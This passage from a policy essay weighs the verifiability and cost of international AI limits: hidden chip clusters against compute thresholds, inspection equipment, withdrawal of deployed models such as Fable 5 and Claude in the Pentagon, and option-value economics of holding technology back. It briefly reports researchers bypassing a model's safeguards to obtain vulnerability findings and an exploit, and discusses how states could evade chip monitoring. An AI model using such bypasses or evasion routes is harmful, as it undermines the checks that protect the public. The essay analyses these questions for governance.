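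| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Less precise arithmetic could cut these times by about half. H100s perform it roughly twice as fast, and major laboratories now widely use it for training.

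A ban at 10²⁷ therefore looks fairly safe from small hidden sites for now. Someone with 10,000 secret chips would need eight years to break it, and someone with 100,000 would need most of a year, during which an employee might reveal the site or satellite images might expose it. But a site at the limit of reliable detection could break a ban at 10²⁴ in about three days, and a single container of 100 chips could do so within a year.

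That is why Scher and colleagues want to monitor every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices. But a hundred separate groups of 16, each too small to be monitored, could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if their owner connected them efficiently. Slow links between sites would lengthen the training, but researchers keep getting better at training over such links.

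### Adding monitors to old chips

Once inspectors have found the old chips, they can monitor them without replacing them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe two kinds of equipment that inspectors could add to existing hardware. A *network tap* copies the data that chips send one another, so that a secure computer can compare it with the work the owner declared. Power sensors help to estimate how much computing the chips have done. Together with older ideas, these would allow a check along the following lines:

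1. The owner moves the chips into a few monitored sites, where inspectors count them and install cameras.
2. The owner keeps a log of every job the chips run.
3. Taps and sensors show whether the log accounts for all the computing.
4. Inspectors pick some of the logged jobs and run them again on a small cluster that both sides trust. If a result does not match, the log may be false.
5. The site passes if the computing left unexplained is too little for a forbidden training run.

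The last step is much easier with a high limit. A site with a million H100s can perform about 10²⁷ operations in a month. If the limit were also 10²⁷, the owner would need to account for only about 4% of the computing to show that the site had not done a forbidden run within the month, though inspectors would have to keep a running total in case a run continued into the next month. With a limit of 10²⁴, the owner would have to account for 99.9%. If sensor readings of the site's total were off by 1%, the error would be ten times the forbidden amount.

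Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but they could not efficiently join a large training run because training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. This would require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any of the owner's code.

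Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has built or seriously tested many of the technical methods, and that a determined state could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Human inspectors could start visiting data centres almost at once, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, but governments would have to open those data centres to them. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on people, including whistleblowers and staff whom inspectors could interview.

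Some functions work best if manufacturers build them into the chip. A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. It would sign its replies with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Today's chips do not protect their keys well enough against a government. A secure processor next to an old chip might work instead, and Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

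Another built-in function is a licence that expires, so the chip stops working unless a regulator renews it. Engineers could add a version of this to some existing chips through a software update, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install it.

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on export-controlled chips. As introduced, the bill mainly covered future exports and would have done little about chips already abroad. At the December 2026 hearing, senators of both parties were still questioning whether existing export controls were adequate.

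### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

There is an argument for not worrying much about old chips, which is that new ones will soon swamp them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. That measures sales and not the total stock, but growth of 2.6 times in a year also works out at a doubling time of about nine months. If the stock keeps doubling at a steady rate, today's chips will be half of it after one doubling, a quarter after two, and so on:

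| Time for the stock to double | Today's share after two years | Today's share after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months (current estimate) | 16% | 6% |
| 10 months | 19% | 8% |
| 18 months | 40% | 25% |

The last row matters because growth may slow. Growth was faster in 2025, when the world's stock tripled, according to Epoch AI. A successful agreement could slow it much further. Of the four proposals with numerical limits, two would also cap chip production, one by Scher and colleagues and the other by Al Ramiah and colleagues. If governments stopped production altogether, today's chips would remain 100% of the stock.

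Scher and colleagues object to the whole argument. They argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, and nothing in the table reduces the number of hidden chips. AI chips generally last for several years, and Epoch AI thinks many sold in 2023 or earlier are still in use.

Old chips also become more useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose that a model needs 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, and that someone has hidden 10,000 H100s:

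| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time for the hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 8 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 12 days |

After three years the hidden chips would be a much smaller share of the world's computing, yet they could train the same model 27 times faster. To cancel out that speedup, two-thirds of them would have to fail every year, far more than expected. A fixed limit would also become too loose. To keep preventing the same abilities, negotiators would have to lower it from 10²⁷ to below 10²⁵ within five years, and much smaller sites could then exceed it.

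The estimate of two-thirds a year is an average, and future progress could be faster or slower. The transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, may have saved about two years' worth of computing at once. AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress further. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on training methods as well as hardware. They admit that this would be controversial. It would also be harder to verify than a cap on chips, because a new method may exist only in a few people's heads.

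### Is it too late to count?

The view that chips are already too dispersed is right about very strict limits. If someone could break the rule within a year using a container of 100 chips, and tens of millions of H100-equivalents are in circulation, no inspector can promise to find every violation. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might catch enough cheats to deter others, so the installed chips do not clearly rule out even these limits. But a government that insisted on near-certainty would have to refuse the agreement.

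The dispersal of chips is a much weaker objection to a training limit around 10²⁷ operations. A cheat would need about 100,000 hidden chips for most of a year, and five companies own most of the world's AI chips. The chips already installed don't rule out such an agreement, but they make it more expensive, because inspectors would have to visit many sites and fit equipment that engineers have not finished designing. Verification will get harder as training methods improve.

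How much turnover helps depends on what the parties fear. If the United States and China mainly want to stop each other from gaining a decisive lead, a cheat's share of total computing power matters most, and a cheat with a million ageing chips would fall further behind every year. If they fear a system that would be dangerous whoever built it, the absolute number of chips matters, and turnover does little to help. Fear of such a system is the main reason for proposals to set limits as strict as 10²⁴.

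Turnover also helps only after someone starts keeping a register of new chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power today and 5 of them are unaccounted for. If governments began tracking every new chip now, those 5 would be less than 1% of the total in two years. If they waited two years and 5% of the larger total were missing, they would have about 32 units to look for. Taiwan and the United States could start much of that tracking under their own laws before any treaty, because nearly all the chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer and most of the designs come from American companies.

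## Withdrawing AI models after release

Finding and registering the world's AI chips would be slow, but a company can withdraw a model running on them in an evening, as Anthropic did with its two newest models on 12 June 2026. The Pentagon, however, needed more than six months that year to replace older versions of Anthropic's model, Claude. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the model.

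### How a provider switches off a model

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the app sends it to the provider along with the name of the model that should answer. The provider's software passes the question to chips that hold that model's weights, then sends back the reply. To withdraw the model, the provider changes this software to refuse requests for that model or redirect them to another. The weights were never on the user's computer, so nothing there has to change.

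A provider can withdraw a model from its customers very quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The figure seems to apply to jobs that OpenAI runs for itself, mainly research and training, but a provider has the same kind of central control over what its customers can use.

The provider still has the weights after a withdrawal of this kind, so it can restore the model as easily as it withdrew it, or keep running it for its own staff. Anyone can check that the model is no longer available to the public, but only someone with access to the data centre could tell whether the company still runs it internally.

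The developer of an open-weight model can delete the original and cancel the licence, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working, even on machines with no internet connection.

Four withdrawals compare as follows:

| Model | In use beforehand | Time to remove | Who objected | What users had instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (hosted) | 3 days | About 5 hours | Anthropic | Older Claude models, then Fable 5 again after 19 days |
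| Claude in classified Pentagon systems | 7 months under its main contract, longer through Palantir | About 6½ months for 90% of the work | Anthropic, military users, contractors, former officials | Models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Nvidia |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (hosted) | 15 months | One day, reversed within days, then final six months later | Individual users | GPT-5 and its successors |
| WizardLM-2 (open-weight) | About a day | Never completed | Hardly anyone | Copies of the same model |

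### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. By 10:29 that evening, the Associated Press had reported that both models were offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). As with SALT II's rule for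 counting missile silos by type, the order affected far more than its target because nobody could tell the cases apart.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards by prompting it in a particular way. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models the company tested could write the same exploit. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of its K2 models.

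If those tests are right, the capability that had alarmed the government was still available in other models after Fable was switched off. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, and officials had not given it a detailed written case that others could compare with its account. But any government that withdraws a single model over a capability would face the same problem, and would first need to check whether other available models have that capability too.

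Anthropic complied with the order but objected that one narrow way around the safeguards did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable had been available for three days, so that number must count people who could have opened it, and very few of them can have come to rely on it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*. The firm described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

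The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

The government got security commitments from Anthropic as well as a software fix. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, report malicious activity, and give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary vetting scheme for new models. The suspension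 gave officials much more leverage than that scheme because Anthropic lost business every day the model was offline.

This episode shows that a government can remove a very advanced model from worldwide use within hours, at least if the provider is under its jurisdiction. It is weaker evidence about whether a permanent ban would work, because everyone involved expected the model to come back and customers had been working without it the week before.

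### Claude in the Pentagon

The US military had been using Claude for much longer. It was the first leading AI model on American classified networks, where it was available through the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. In February 2026, before the break, a senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) expected disentangling Claude to be "an enormous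 pain in the ass". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said in an interview covered by Fortune (2026) that Pentagon leaders had a "whoa moment" when they saw how much they depended on one supplier.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Most had to stop at once, but PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that he gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

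*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Air Force Times on 19 March, is the best account of the early difficulties. Staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Palantir had used Claude's programming tool to build parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild some of them. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

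Some of the delay was deliberate. Developers were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement. Staff working under a treaty might also delay if they expected it to collapse.

The pace of withdrawal also varied. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel said his service would not use Claude in Maven at all, Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

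The six months ran out at the end of August, before the transition was complete. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the transition had "been great". Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact.

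Toh and Mullins (2026) doubted this later that month, writing in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was far from clear that the military had ended its reliance on Anthropic. They cite a BBC report that the military was relying more on OpenAI, but their evidence that it was still struggling to remove Claude consists of articles from March, including the Reuters one, and so cannot contradict a claim about September.

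Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound easy, and neither published anything that would let an outsider check their claims. "No operational impact" is hard to reconcile with analysts going back to Excel, unless they did so only briefly. Most likely, a few months of real disruption were followed by a fairly complete replacement, in roughly half the time Saunders had expected. It helped that OpenAI, Google and xAI were already supplying the Pentagon's unclassified systems and that their models were improving. In March, a contractor complained to Reuters that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers. By September, Michael claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster.

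Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in the summer, but in September an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former national security officials asked in October for a rehearing. Their main objection was that the Pentagon had punished a contractor for its views.

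### Replacing a supplier and giving up a capability

The Pentagon replaced one AI supplier and kept using AI. Military demand does not seem to have dropped even briefly. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reports that in April start-ups that had struggled to get meetings were taking calls from generals. By September, one official had told staff not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once.

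A limitation agreement might require much more than switching from Claude to ChatGPT, which kept nearly all of the time that large language models save in planning air strikes. It might ban their use in that planning altogether. Sankar says that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If those 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, the software has reduced 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar sells the software and may exaggerate, but even a tenth of that saving would be very hard to give up.

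The Pentagon's experience is therefore weak evidence of how difficult such a ban would be. It does suggest that a rule against one unsafe model or one careless company is feasible even after a large organisation has built its work around the product, provided an acceptable substitute exists. Michael has since insisted on several suppliers, so substitutes are easier to find and the military no longer depends on any one company. This makes the next supplier easier to drop, but it also makes the military's overall use of AI harder to disrupt.

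### GPT-4o

Users' attachment to a particular product can still lead a company to reverse a withdrawal, as happened with OpenAI in August 2025. On 7 August it released GPT-5 and removed older models, including the popular GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Developers could still use GPT-4o through a separate paid interface, but ordinary users lost it without warning.

Many users were upset. Some had built working routines around the model, and others had treated it as a friend and described losing it as a bereavement. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back, and the company restored it within days. He later wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake.

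OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. It announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model on 13 February. Users protested again, but the company said that only 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o each day. Only paying subscribers could choose the model by then, which helped keep that share low. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, that was still about 800,000 people. Between the two attempts, OpenAI had also given its newer models a warmer manner and more adjustable personalities, which probably won over some of the objectors.

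The protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o are poor evidence that the public would never accept limits on AI, though they are sometimes interpreted that way. The protesters wanted the older model even though GPT-5 was more capable. A treaty that capped the training of new models would not have taken GPT-4o away from anyone, and might have given OpenAI a reason to keep it longer.

### Evidence of dependence on AI itself

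Very little research has measured what people lose when they have no AI at all. The closest thing to an experiment took place in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. The Italian data-protection authority had ordered the company at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block's effect on programmers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italian users' output fell by around half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time, so part of the recovery may have come from people who kept using ChatGPT.

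Their later analysis of more than 36,000 users found a different pattern. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The effects were temporary in both analyses. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, so few people can have forgotten how to work without it.

*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* by Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that stock trading volumes fell during ChatGPT outages. Some investors evidently used it when deciding what to buy, but an investor who waits a few hours for a service to come back may still be able to do without it.

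A survey by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson is more relevant to a treaty because it asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up all generative AI for a month. The average for users in 2025 was $98, about five times the price of a standard monthly ChatGPT subscription, so people clearly got more from these tools than they paid for. But many households could lose that amount without hardship.

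All of this predates the AI agents that now do much of the work in some offices. One American official told Vincent in September 2026 that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which had AI models but could not run agents or connect to an inbox. If the estimate is roughly right, this official already worked about twelve times faster with advanced AI tools than with basic ones.

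There seems to be no public study of a hospital, bank or army that lost every AI tool for several months. Without one, it is a guess to claim either that society can no longer do without AI or that it could easily adapt. Governments could learn something fairly cheaply by running drills in which a department works without AI for a week.

### Models that nobody can recall

In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later, saying it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. 404 Media reported that people had already downloaded the files and posted them elsewhere. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly within about a week. Meta had some of the links removed, but copies kept circulating.

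If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the order of 12 June would have achieved almost nothing. Foreign users would have had three days to download the weights, and anyone with a copy could have retrained it to ignore its safeguards. The separate classifiers that screened Fable's requests would not have screened requests to these copies, because the classifiers run on Anthropic's computers.

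How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. The best ones are now mostly Chinese and trail the leading hosted models by some months. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Training with benchmarks in mind can inflate a model's score on such an index, so the gap in everyday use may be larger. The gap also varies by task. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model, but Kimi K2.7 did as well as Fable on the single vulnerability in the Amazon report.

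Withdrawing the best hosted model would keep its abilities from the public only until an open-weight model caught up. If open-weight models were three months behind, even a permanent ban would be effective for only about three months. It would be effective for longer only if it also stopped the next open-weight release.

Governments can still restrict how widely people use a published model, because large models need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2, takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 chips, and an operator would probably buy two standard servers with eight chips each. At $25,000 a chip, the 16 chips would cost $400,000. A medium-sized company or a criminal group could afford that, and compressed versions of the model need half as many chips or fewer.

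Those 16 chips would narrowly escape the monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose, which starts above 16 H100-equivalents. They could serve an office, but offering the model to millions of people takes thousands of chips, usually in the data centres of large cloud companies, and a government can order those companies to stop hosting it. Most of the public would then lose easy access, while determined users with their own hardware would keep it. This might be enough for a model that is dangerous only in mass use, perhaps because it manipulates people, but not for one that can help a single user to build a biological weapon.

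Future releases are easier to control because developers can still keep unpublished weights private. A rule could require safety tests before anyone publishes the weights of a model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The United States could impose this rule on American companies but would need China's agreement to cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Those developers have gained users worldwide by giving their models away, and the Chinese government may not want to stop them.

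After its dispute with Anthropic, the US government has its own reason to value open-weight models, because no supplier can switch them off. Sankar listed such models, including Nvidia's Nemotron, among the Pentagon's replacements for Claude. But no supplier could switch off copies downloaded by a foreign army either, so an inspector trying to enforce a later ban could not ask a provider to withdraw them.

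## When early restraint costs less than later rollback

A government that might want to restrict an open-weight model has to decide before release, when it knows least about the model. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, starting with decisions about forests and rivers. Their work can be used to compare the cost of holding a technology back with the expected cost of removing it later.

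### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs justifies restricting it in some important cases. Henry (1974) reached much the same result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain value with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

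Suppose a company wants to dam a valley. From next year the dam will be worth 100. The untouched valley will be worth either 20 or 160, depending on what biologists find there. Both outcomes are equally likely, so its average value is 90. A planner who compares these averages would approve the dam today. But if the planner waits for the biologists, the company can build the dam if the valley is worth 20 and leave the valley alone if it is worth 160. The result is then either 100 or 160, an average of 130. Being able to decide later is therefore worth 30, and the planner should wait unless the dam would earn more than 30 in its first year.

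Economists call that 30 the *option value*. Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that it can never be negative, but that it is zero if the planner learns nothing by waiting, as when the biologists never report. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone built anything. That assumption is reasonable for a survey of a valley but much more doubtful for AI, because people learn a lot about a model by using it.

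The original proofs also covered only simple cases, such as a yes-or-no decision, whereas most proposed limits on AI concern amounts. Later economists thought the result often failed when the planner could choose how much to build. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it still holds widely and the real exceptions are unusual. A hasty ban can destroy options as well as preserve them. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can also be irreversible, for example when firms buy equipment that has only one use.

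### A two-period example

Suppose a government can let companies deploy an AI system now, or hold it back for one period while researchers study it. Holding it back forgoes a benefit B. The system has probability p of being harmful, in which case the government would roll it back at a cost R, because leaving it in place would do greater damage H. If the researchers always find out in time whether the system is harmful, a government that holds back never has to roll one back. Holding back is therefore better if the expected cost of rollback, pR, exceeds B.

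Let B be 10, p be 0.2 and H be 200:

| If the system proves harmful | Expected loss from deploying first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback costs 30 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | Deploy first |
| Rollback costs 80 | 0.2 × 80 = 16 | Hold back |
| Rollback is impossible | 0.2 × 200 = 40 | Hold back |
| Rollback costs 30, but the parties can verify it only 70% of the time | 0.2 × (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 200) = 16.2 | Hold back |
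| Rollback costs nothing, but the parties can verify it only 70% of the time | 0.2 × 0.3 × 200 = 12 | Hold back |

In the last two rows, the parties abandon the rollback whenever they cannot verify it, so the full damage follows. At a rollback cost of 30, deploying first is better only if verification works at least 88% of the time. In the last row, doubts about verification would be enough to justify holding the system back even if removing it were free.

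The example leaves out rivals. If holding back also lets another country take a lead worth 8, the cost of holding back rises from 10 to 18, and deploying first is the better choice even when rollback costs 80. According to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026), Trump made this kind of objection to a slowdown in September. An agreement binding both countries would remove the extra 8 only if each believed the other was complying.

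It also assumes that research alone reveals the harm. If research does so only half the time, and the government otherwise deploys the system and later rolls it back at the same cost of 80, holding back saves 8 on average instead of 16. That is less than the 10 that holding back costs, so deploying first costs less on average.

Finally, a company may deploy a system even when restraint would be better for society, because others would bear part of the rollback cost. Suppose the company collects the whole benefit of 10, and there is a 20% chance of a rollback costing 80. If the company would bear a quarter of that cost, its expected cost is 4, so it will deploy. Society's expected cost is 16, more than the benefit, so it would be better off if the company didn't.

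Whether to hold back still depends on p, the chance of harm, and informed people's estimates of p for advanced AI are as far apart as 1% and 50%. Someone who estimates 1% should deploy first even if rollback is impossible, since the expected loss is only 2, while someone who estimates 50% should hold back whenever rollback costs more than 20.

### How quickly to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

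Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model adoption as gradual rather than as a single decision. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster will reveal it at an unpredictable time and damage every sector using the technology, in proportion to the technology's power. Some of those sectors can then switch back, but the rest cannot.

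A planner in this economy switches a sector when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The expected loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to get stuck, and how much society would then lose in all later years. Every year without a disaster makes a flaw less likely, so the planner gradually switches more sectors, starting with the least harmful.

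For their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial chance of a flaw at 20% and the average time before it shows at 20 years. Half of the sectors using the technology get stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Putting these numbers into their adoption rule gives roughly the following:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that a flaw exists | Sectors switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors switched if it grows 3.8% a year |
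|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

After the first couple of decades, the planner adopts the faster-growing technology more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, a yearly loss of 1 that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500. The benefits are also larger, but most of them come in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of them.

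The table depends on the model's assumptions and is not a timetable for AI. In the model, the two technologies start out equally productive, so early adopters gain nothing at first, and society learns about the new one's flaw at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, which would favour trying it in a few sectors. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. Faster adoption may also be right if regulators can prevent misuse directly.

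The paper's finding about firms is more durable. A firm that bears only part of the damage adopts the technology too early, and the sectors that adopt it first may be the ones where society has most to lose. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors decide when to adopt it, which improves on leaving all firms alone.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) address the assumption about learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm learns about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass, and it cannot reverse an expansion. They prove that the safest policy for a regulator who does not know what the firm knows is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may expand in each period and is adjusted as evidence comes in. The regulator never has to make a slower firm speed up, because the firm's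 caution leaves society no worse off. But the proof assumes a single firm and a regulator who can enforce the cap, so the result has little bearing on two rival governments that cannot inspect each other.

### What has been spent on data centres and what a limit would destroy

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year, though not all of it on AI. Their spending since they were founded now exceeds $2 trillion.

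A government considering a limit should ignore most of that $2 trillion, because the money is gone whatever it decides. Take a data centre that costs $10 billion to build and will earn $12 billion over its life, after running costs. (This ignores interest.) The cost of a limit depends on when it arrives and what it covers:

- A ban before construction costs the owner $2 billion in expected profit.
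- A ban on all use after construction costs $12 billion in income. Adding the $10 billion already spent would count the same money twice, since the owner was going to recover it out of that income.
- A cap on large training runs costs much less. If the owner uses 30% of the chips for such runs, and can rent those chips out for half as much to answer users' questions, it loses 15% of its income, or $1.8 billion.

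The first two figures show why rollback gets more expensive once builders have finished. The third suggests that an agreement to limit training could be affordable even then, unlike a complete shutdown. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training and about $2 billion on serving users. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to final training runs for released models. A training cap would still disappoint investors counting on better models, but it would keep existing chips and models competitive for longer.

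Anthropic shows how much of the money is still only promised. The company's share-offering documents put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion on 2 November, and an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. The first-half expense below comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the commitments from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026):

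| Anthropic | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure expense, January to June 2026 | 8.9 |
| Commitments due in the year after 30 September 2026 | 70.7 |
| Commitments due by the end of 2030, including those above | 451.6 |
| All commitments, to 2045 | 900.9 |

About half of the total falls due after 2030, and some of the facilities are not yet operating. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the earlier total is conditional or can be terminated. The conditions include suppliers finding sites, securing funding and getting regulatory approval, so officials may be able to stop some of the construction without breaking any contract.

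Most of the remaining spending is harder to avoid. About 80% of the $518 billion in an earlier draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report. If a treaty prevented Anthropic from using capacity it had ordered from Google, Anthropic would still owe the money. The payment would mostly be a transfer from Anthropic to Google, because Google could still use the chips for other work.

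Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the coming year, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, so it needs to keep growing. If it could not pay, its lenders could lose money too. One vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Each lender and guarantor therefore has a reason to oppose a strict limit on AI.

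Governments also worry about growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. A limit would have reduced growth by less than that, because many of the chips were imports, which do not add to American output, and because some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other industries without the boom.

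### What Germany paid to close its reactors

Germany's exit from nuclear power gives an idea of what a government may owe when it closes something it had permitted. A 2002 law capped how much more electricity each reactor could produce. In late 2010 parliament extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in Japan a few months later, parliament reversed itself. It closed eight of the country's 17 reactors immediately and set closing dates for the other nine.

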